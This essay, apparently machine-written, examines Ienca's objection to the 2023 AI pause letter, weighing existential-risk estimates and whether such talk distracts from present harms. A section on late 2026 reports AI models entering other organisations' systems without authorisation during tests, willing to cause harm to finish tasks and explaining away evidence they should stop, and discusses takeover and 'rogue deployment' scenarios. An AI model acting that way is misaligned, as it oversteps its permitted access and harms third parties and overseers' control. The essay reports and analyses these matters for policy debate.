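# Marcello Ienca's "Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons" and the case for the 2023 pause letter

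## The pause letter and Ienca's objection

In April 2023, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the ethicist Marcello Ienca's comment *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons* (2023). It responded to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute whose signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Ienca objected that the case for stopping rested on speculative existential risk, roughly the chance that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. He argued that governance should target the concrete harms AI was already causing. Many researchers raised similar objections that spring, and the disagreement over which dangers AI policy should address first has continued since.

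### The demand for a pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal organisations calling for more regulation of AI. FLI dated its letter 22 March 2023 and published it about a week later. Commentators soon called it the pause letter.

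FLI called on all laboratories to immediately stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The halt had to be public and verifiable and cover all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. GPT-4 was a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict, and so to produce, more text. OpenAI had released it that same month, and no publicly available system was clearly stronger. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (31 March) credited it with human-like conversation, composing songs and summarising long documents.

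In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on the use of systems already on the market. It was less clear which systems the pause would cover. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter contains no measure of power. The FAQ refers to models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test, since a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one.

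Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI placed the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they have good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger a system's potential effects, the stronger those grounds must be. In support, FLI cited OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. FLI also pointed to technologies on which society had already "hit pause", including human cloning and germline modification. Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on regulatory measures such as watermarking and liability for harm.

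Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, headed the list of signatories. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the author Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March. There were 27,565 by 5 May, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a PDF copy of the letter, and the letter's web page showed 31,810 in 2026, so nearly nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first six weeks. Some early names were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, citing Vice, listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping among them, and reported that FLI had since begun to verify each new signatory.

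The laboratories did not pause. Futurism's *Steves Unite*, an article on a later FLI letter, said the 2023 letter had done "pretty much nothing" and noted that OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

### Four questions, and how many concern the present

FLI gave its reasons largely as four questions about what society should allow. It asked whether machines should be free to swamp the public with propaganda and falsehoods, and whether to automate every job, even those that people find rewarding. It also asked whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day surpass humans and take their place, and whether to risk losing control of civilization.

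Only the question about propaganda plainly concerns the present. In March 2023, GPT-4 and its rivals could already produce false and misleading text in large quantities. The jobs question is partly about the present, since employers could already hand some tasks to software, but automating *all* the jobs was a projection. Replacement by nonhuman minds and loss of control would both require systems far more capable than any that existed in 2023.

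The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were less generous. Within days of the letter, they published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour are three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the letter presented a futuristic version of each and ignored the version already hurting people. They have a point about the letter's question on jobs. The charge is harder to sustain against its question on propaganda, though FLI phrased even that as a choice still to come.

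### Ienca and his comment

Ienca came to this debate from neuroethics, the study of the moral questions that brain science raises. According to his profile at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *Prof. Dr. Marcello Ienca*, he studied philosophy and cognitive science, took a doctorate in biomedical ethics at Basel in 2018 and then worked at ETH Zurich. In 2021 he founded the Intelligent Systems Ethics Group at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. TUM appointed him professor of Ethics of AI and Neuroscience in 2023, the year of the comment. His best-known work is on neurorights, proposed human rights that would protect people's brains and mental lives from misuse of technologies that can record or alter brain activity. The OECD biography *Marcello Ienca* describes his research programme as covering both biological and artificial intelligent systems.

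Ienca's writing on AI has mostly dealt with systems that people already use and the rules for them. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, with Anna Jobin and Effy Vayena; its sources range from Deutsche Telekom to the Australian government. *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (Ienca, 2023), published three months after the comment, discusses social media, microtargeted advertising and personalised search, and the worry that such tools can steer large numbers of people more subtly than older techniques could. This focus makes his position on the pause letter unsurprising, but it doesn't show what he thinks about extinction, since a scholar can study present harms without judging remote ones unimportant.

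In a comment published on 17 April 2023, Ienca argued that the letter rested on speculative existential risk and that governance should target concrete, present harms. This account relies on that thesis, the title and the publication record, not the comment's full text, so it attributes nothing more detailed to him.

### The objection in four steps

Some argument has to connect the two halves of the thesis. One reconstruction follows, though the wording and the division into steps are not Ienca's.

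1. The letter's case for a pause rests on existential risk.
2. That risk is too speculative to guide policy.
3. Stressing it draws attention away from present harms.
4. Governance should therefore target present harms.

The connecting steps follow arguments made by other critics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, reports that "virtually all critics" of the pause letter and a later Center for AI Safety statement faulted them for neglecting AI's current social problems. The paper gives no count, but its description fits the 2023 reactions. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the letter "distracts from the real issues and makes it harder to address them", which is step 3 almost word for word.

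An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a deadly accident or a deep recession does not qualify. Present harms are those that AI systems already in use are causing, such as discrimination, misinformation or injury to users. *Stochastic Parrots Day*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), adds the example of exploited workers who filter hateful content. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, draw a similar distinction between doomsday predictions and immediate concerns such as bias.

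A speculative risk is one that people infer from argument or projection, with no record of past cases from which to estimate how often it happens. Calling a risk speculative describes the evidence for it and leaves open whether the risk is large or small. Critics tend to confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk. In a 2024 interview that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Speculative" is much easier to defend than "very unlikely", because one can say that nobody knows the probability without saying that it is low. Step 2 requires only that the risk is speculative and that policy should not rest on speculative risks.

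The categories also overlap. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher FLI cited, had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. If she is right, a policy aimed at present systems is partly a policy about existential risk. She still disliked the letter, and said that important non-existential risks do not get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

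Readers can check step 1 against the letter. The word "extinction" does not appear in it, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in its footnotes. But the letter mentions minds that replace us and losing control of our civilization, which both amount to existential risk. The text therefore supports the weaker claim that existential risk was one part of the case, and probably the part that made it most urgent. A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), listed misinformation first among the risks. The signatories also had their own reasons, which Struckman and Kupiec (2023) gathered for *Why They're Worried* by interviewing some of them.

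Step 3, the distraction claim, is instead a causal claim about what people and governments attend to. It could be false even if the letter's reasons were as weak as Ienca thought, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If steps 1 and 2 are right but the distraction claim is wrong, then FLI argued badly for a pause but did not harm work on discrimination or misinformation, and the letter left the case for addressing those harms unchanged.

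The conclusion also doesn't settle whether a pause is a good idea. Someone could accept all four steps and still support a pause, say because regulators need time to catch up with products already on sale, or accept them and think a pause useless. Ienca's title is compatible with both positions because it criticizes the reasons for pausing, and reading it as plain opposition to a pause goes beyond its wording.

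### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The closest parallel to Ienca's objection came two and a half weeks earlier, from people whose work FLI had cited. The letter's list of supporting research began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They compare a language model to a parrot because it strings words together from patterns in its training text, with no grasp of the context in which people will read them. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* pointed out that none of the paper's concerns centred on AI becoming too powerful. Tegmark answered, in comments to Reuters, that citing a researcher means claiming their support only for the sentence with the citation, in this case the opening one about "profound risks to society and humanity", not for the whole letter.

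The four replied on 31 March with a statement (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) listing harms they said were already under way: the exploitation of workers and the taking of data to build commercial products, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They described FLI as a longtermist organisation, meaning one guided by the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they tied it to a vision of enhanced posthumans colonising space, and they were "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed. They warned that an imagined utopia or apocalypse is a dangerous distraction.

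DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* was fairly specific about regulation. Its summary listed transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices. Transparency meant that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should have to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. Accountability meant that the firms that build and deploy a tool are responsible for making it safe. All of these duties could apply to GPT-4 as it stood.

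The statement closely matches the reconstruction's distraction claim and its conclusion. It goes further than step 2, because its authors treated powerful digital minds as imaginary, whereas a speculative risk may turn out to be real. They also made a complaint that is not in the four steps, that talk of such minds is hype that inflates what the products can do and moves responsibility from the companies to the machines. A reader who takes existential risk seriously but thinks the evidence for it is thin could accept Ienca's thesis and reject this part of the statement.

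Even so, Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. They objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations.

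## Whether the letter's reasons were too speculative

Step 1 of the reconstruction, that the case for a pause rested on existential risk, is partly true of the letter's text but poorly describes the reasons of many people who signed it. In April and May 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, and added nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection in the hope of more replies. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails, and interviewed 21 signatories. The group included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives, on five continents.

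Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request and "that the reasons were the wrong ones", which is very close to Ienca's title. He signed anyway because the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact. Others wanted to give cautious companies a justification for holding back, or to get regulators moving. The signatories described at length their worries about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud, lost jobs, badly paid data labellers and the power of a few companies. A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind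 would be reason enough not to build such systems.

Struckman and Kupiec admit to a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they emailed contributed nothing, and MIT is overrepresented, so we can't infer from their study what share of all the signatories feared extinction. But it does show that some of the experts whose names gave the letter credibility signed for quite different reasons.

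Holger Hoos, an AI researcher who holds a Humboldt professorship in Germany, gave his reasons in an interview with the Humboldt Foundation, *Europe must invest in AI*. He wanted to use the pause to find the weaknesses in current systems and work out what regulation they needed. He also disliked that Microsoft and Google had almost no competition, and proposed a public European AI centre costing roughly €10 billion. He did not mention extinction. By contrast, O'Callahan (2023), a programmer at Google writing in a personal capacity, says in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* that he signed because he agreed with what the letter said and expected the actions it called for to do good.

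Ienca objects to the letter's reasons, and he can fault only the ones FLI published, because those are what laboratories and governments read. Hoos's own reasons cannot make up for a weak argument in the letter, and by signing he lent his authority to all of it. But refuting FLI's argument about the loss of control does not refute Hoos's case for a break, which concerns systems already on sale.

Step 2 is harder to judge because "speculative" has at least three meanings. A critic may mean that a risk has no precedent, that it is improbable, or that nobody can estimate it. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

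### Without precedent

When FLI published its letter, no AI system had ever taken control of a country, let alone a civilisation. An objector can point out that most safety rules come from accidents, after which investigators work out what failed and regulators forbid it. Without an accident to study, regulators would find it hard to tell which rule would prevent one, or to check afterwards whether a six-month pause had helped. By contrast, a discriminatory hiring tool leaves victims and records that a regulator can count before and after a rule comes in.

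Tegmark answered the charge of futurism on 27 April 2023, ten days after Ienca's comment appeared, though he was not replying to Ienca. He was speaking at *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, an online event held by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The moderator, Pegah Maham, said people found it hard to imagine being replaced by AI or losing control of it because they had no earlier example to go by. Tegmark replied that people who do not work on a technology often think it more remote than it is. He said a very famous physicist had dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Many AI researchers, he said, had likewise expected machines to need another 30 to 50 years to outperform people at all tasks, and then language turned out to be much easier than they had thought.

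The nuclear story is weaker evidence than Tegmark wanted. It shows that a confident dismissal can be wrong within a day, but not how often such dismissals are wrong, and enthusiasts have also predicted many technologies that never arrived. His point about language was better because anyone could check it by using GPT-4.

He also conceded, "We're not worried about GPT-4 wiping us out." He was worried about what would come "quite soon after it". The danger he described lay in systems nobody had yet built, so there could be no record of their behaviour. This also fits the scope of the pause FLI wanted.

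More generally, demanding a precedent would rule out action on any extinction risk, however well people understood the mechanism, because nobody can ever study a past case of human extinction. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to ask for other kinds of evidence.

### Improbable

A critic might say instead that the risk is real but tiny. For AI to end human control, someone has to build far more capable systems, those systems have to pursue goals their makers did not intend, safeguards have to fail, and people have to be unable to recover. If each step has an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 10% each, it is 1 in 10,000. Maham pressed Tegmark on this too, noting the many uncertain steps between a model that writes well and a civilisation that has lost control. Tegmark agreed that nobody could be sure.

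He replied by citing a recent survey in which "roughly speaking, half of all AI researchers" gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He did not name it, but the figures match AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for that outcome was 5%, though 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

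Tegmark had the numbers about right but described them loosely. His "half of all AI researchers" were at most about 350 people, or 8% of those AI Impacts contacted. "Extremely bad" can also cover outcomes short of extinction, and the answers were conditional on the machines existing. AI Impacts also asked some respondents more directly about the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was again 5%.

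Tegmark compared the result to boarding a Lufthansa flight after learning that half the engineers who built the plane gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison makes the survey seem more reliable than it is, because aircraft engineers know the plane and have decades of crash records, whereas the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had designed. But Tegmark concluded only that such odds are worth discussing, and the survey is good enough to support that conclusion.

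*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), published that July in reply to an editorial in *Nature*, argues that the worse a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price is a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly is a historian who then directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Emergency rooms apply the same rule to chest pain. Doctors test many healthy people, because a needless test does far less harm than sending home someone with a heart attack.

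Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for some 270 years and expected to lose one. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

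Price and Connelly wanted a much stricter standard for AI because it would put eight billion people at risk rather than seven people. They borrowed one from commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year, and have about three serious accidents a year. That is roughly one accident per 12 million flights, which they rounded to 1 in 10 million. They offered this figure as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

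The survey's median of 5% is 500,000 times that bound. Sceptics' figures can exceed it too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, but even a risk of 0.01% would be a thousand times the bound. So a critic who calls the risk "very unlikely" has not yet given a reason to ignore it.

The borrowed number is a risk per flight, and Price and Connelly do not say whether the equivalent of a flight for AI is one model, one year, or the whole future of the technology. And if the acceptable probability should fall as the stakes rise, a standard taken from airliners is too lax. If a failed launch kills seven people, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 means 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. To keep expected deaths that low with eight billion lives at stake, the probability would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion, and nobody could show that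 any important technology meets such a standard.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities always count, a person can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a later version of the argument, Price (2023) considered the objection reasonable but irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities "are very far from tiny". That answer works only if the claimed probabilities deserve some trust. The rule also covers only whether to take a risk seriously, so someone who accepts it could still prefer safety research or licensing to a pause.

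### Impossible to estimate

The objection is strongest against estimates of the probability of doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects estimates from prominent figures, ranging from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Hinton at 10–20%. These people did not all mean the same thing by doom, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions about future systems. Such a wide range is almost no help to a regulator deciding how much delay is justified.

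The surveys have a similar weakness. In 2022 AI Impacts asked another subset of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, although the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to random variation between the groups or to people's tendency to find specific stories more believable than general ones. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% from a self-selected audience at Harvard. The question was adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%.

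Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those her team contacted. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so it should not have drawn people worried about extinction. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same median, 5%, as the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge that worried volunteers skewed the result, but it is less reassuring about the respondents' expertise. Perhaps 5% is what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

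Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and wants readers to treat them as rough estimates. She argues for using them because governments cannot avoid guessing, since a decision to let training continue also depends on a guess about how large the risk is. Price similarly argues that risk managers often work with contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to go on either.

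Price and Connelly's rule helps only if we have some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who believes only that the chance lies between 0.1% and 20% can apply it easily, since the whole range is far above the threshold, but someone with no idea at all has nothing to compare with the threshold. Price would require anyone who wants to set the risk aside to show that it is tiny. But that reasoning applies to every catastrophe that someone can describe and nobody can quantify, including those a pause might cause, for instance by giving a less careful developer the lead. So under complete ignorance the rule doesn't settle whether to pause.

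Evidence of how advanced systems behave would help, but FLI described none in the letter and left that to its footnotes. Critics in April 2023 could fairly complain that FLI had asked for a drastic measure without making the argument for it. Step 2 is the stronger claim that the risk was too speculative to guide policy at all, and neither the missing precedent nor the poor estimates establish that.

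### What had changed by late 2026

Later events bear on whether the risk is still speculative, though they cannot improve the argument FLI made in 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

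Anthropic found two faults in the models' conduct. They were reckless, willing to cause harm to finish the task, and their reasoning was biased, in that they explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. One model did stop once it realised the systems were real, though Anthropic's reruns suggested that it might easily have carried on. The company's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. When it later simulated the worst incident, its newer models took the harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved.

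The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. This is its own account of its own products, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately. Even so, AI systems have now overstepped their limits in practice, not only in thought experiments. The damage was limited, and the models were carrying out their assigned tasks, but in the wrong place and with too little care.

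METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The finding is a judgement about what agents could do, which is weaker evidence than an incident.

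Tegmark had mostly offered impressions of the pace of progress, which METR has now measured at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at about twice what it had been. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

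Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it does not show that anyone is losing control. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low.

The bleakest forecast that autumn came from Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in a Toronto lecture in November. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run things on Earth as humans do today, and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance for the next year alone at about one in ten, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts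 AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow a government. This figure and his 10% may rest on different assumptions. If they can be combined, they imply that Christiano thinks such an AI would more likely than not refrain from a takeover, at least within the year. He knows these systems far better than most of the people who answered the 2022 survey. His 10% is still a judgement, and a reader who in 2023 thought such numbers impossible to verify has no new way to verify this one.

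By December 2026, people have watched AI systems break into real networks, cause harm in pursuit of a task and explain away evidence that they should stop. METR has measured faster progress at one leading laboratory. It is still an inference that future systems will pursue their own goals against human wishes, that they will defeat a determined effort to shut them down, and that humanity could not recover. Some of the risk's early steps have precedents, but none of the later steps that would make it existential do.

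## Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

A risk that nobody can estimate may still deserve discussion if discussing it has little downside. If the distraction claim (step 3 of the reconstruction) is right, discussing existential risk has a considerable downside, because it draws attention away from present harms.

Attention can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers can test public concern by showing people warnings of extinction and asking whether they still worry about bias. Measuring media coverage requires counting stories about both kinds of danger over several years. Grant records show where research money goes, and hearings, committee reports and bills show how lawmakers spend their time. Evidence about one of the four may not apply to the others. People can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a Senate subcommittee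 that spends a morning on rogue AI can't spend the same morning on hiring software.

### The charge and Tegmark's reply

In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, mentioned the pause letter among recent warnings about AI and urged people to focus on today's problems. A month later, a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made the strongest version of the charge. Many critics only asserted that talk of existential risk crowds out present harms, but Nature's editors described two ways this could happen.

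The editors argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the arguments for regulating them. They also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities go unheard. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors concluded, in a line that Price quotes, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

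Both mechanisms could operate even if the public still cared as much about discrimination, so the editorial is harder to answer than the usual complaint. But the first mechanism could also have the opposite effect. A company that tells legislators its product may end civilisation gives them a reason to regulate it. FLI also wanted audits, liability and a halt to training, which few technology firms would welcome.

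Tegmark had answered the simpler charge of distraction in April, at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung event. He said that objecting to talk of losing control was like refusing to discuss climate change ten years away because it distracts from traffic accidents. He also denied that attention to AI is fixed, arguing that people spend so much less time on loss of control, bias and deepfakes combined than on the Kardashians that attention to all three could grow at once.

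The climate comparison is less apt than it sounds. Road safety and climate policy mostly have separate ministries, budgets and experts, so neither loses much when the other is in the news. But the two kinds of AI danger are often handled by the same committees and the same few staff who understand the technology. Tegmark also admitted that FLI had left important nearer-term issues out of the letter. His remark about the Kardashians holds up better because it makes the dispute quantitative.

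### Share and amount

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public gives AI's dangers 100 units of attention a year, 80% of it to present harms. If an alarming letter raises the total to 200 units and cuts the share for present harms to 60%, the attention they receive still rises from 80 units to 120. If the total rises only to 120, the same 60% share leaves them with 72 units, a loss of 8. At that share, present harms gain attention only if the total exceeds about 133 units.

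Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, makes the same point without numbers in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He notes that if two neighbouring fields share a fixed amount of attention, one field's gain is the other's loss, but if interest in one persuades people that the whole area matters, total attention grows and the other field gets some of the increase. He thinks only evidence can show which happens.

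But even good evidence of growth can mislead. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have raised the total to 200 units and left the share for present harms at 80%, or 160 units. With the letter, present harms get 120 units, which is 40 more than at the start but 40 fewer than they would have had without it. Detecting this loss requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the letter, which is much harder than comparing 2022 with 2023.

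### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi made that comparison for individuals in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how large its impact would be.

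The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they also made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

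One result is weak evidence that existential risk does distract from present harms. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The third study was not an exact repeat, because its participants rated every kind of outcome, while each participant in the second rated only one.

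A larger limitation is that participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislator with little time has to prioritize. The participants also answered about a year after the pause letter, when even the control group had probably seen a lot of alarming coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

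Häggström describes another experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. Warnings of extinction may also compete poorly for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy, report that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the claim that these warnings distract the public looks weaker, and so does the case for FLI's choice of message.

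### Coverage and research money

Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but this does not show how many stories about bias editors would otherwise have run. The evidence on coverage is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from a December 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk camp. He looked at Google searches, social-media followings, foundation grants and new policies.

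Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after that spring's warnings than in the months before. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally, and for most topics could not distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. These estimates assume that the other influences on each search trend are independent of one another, which is unlikely.

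Grants are more concrete evidence. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's current harms, but gave no timetable.

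Häggström thinks the review points "quite clearly" to a net gain for AI ethics, but he warns against drawing strong conclusions about causes. Both points seem right. The figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but ChatGPT was raising interest in all AI topics, so work on present harms might have gained even more without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, and may have settled the August ones before the letter had any influence.

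*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, still lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### Lawmakers' time

Grunewald's evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national bodies could best handle the other harms. Leaving those harms to other bodies is reasonable for a summit, though it would be a poor rule for a parliament to follow.

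Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach concludes that participants did sideline present harms, but mainly by talking about future benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat that current systems could not do it. Blumenthal also dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, issues that do not depend on superhuman machines.

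The hearings partly support Nature's editors. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, so the same picture of powerful AI served as both a warning and a sales pitch. Technology companies were also prominent, though Leach overstates this by calling the participants overwhelmingly industry representatives. Leach's appendix links 13 of the 21 witnesses to the technology industry, past or present, and only nine of those 13 have no other label.

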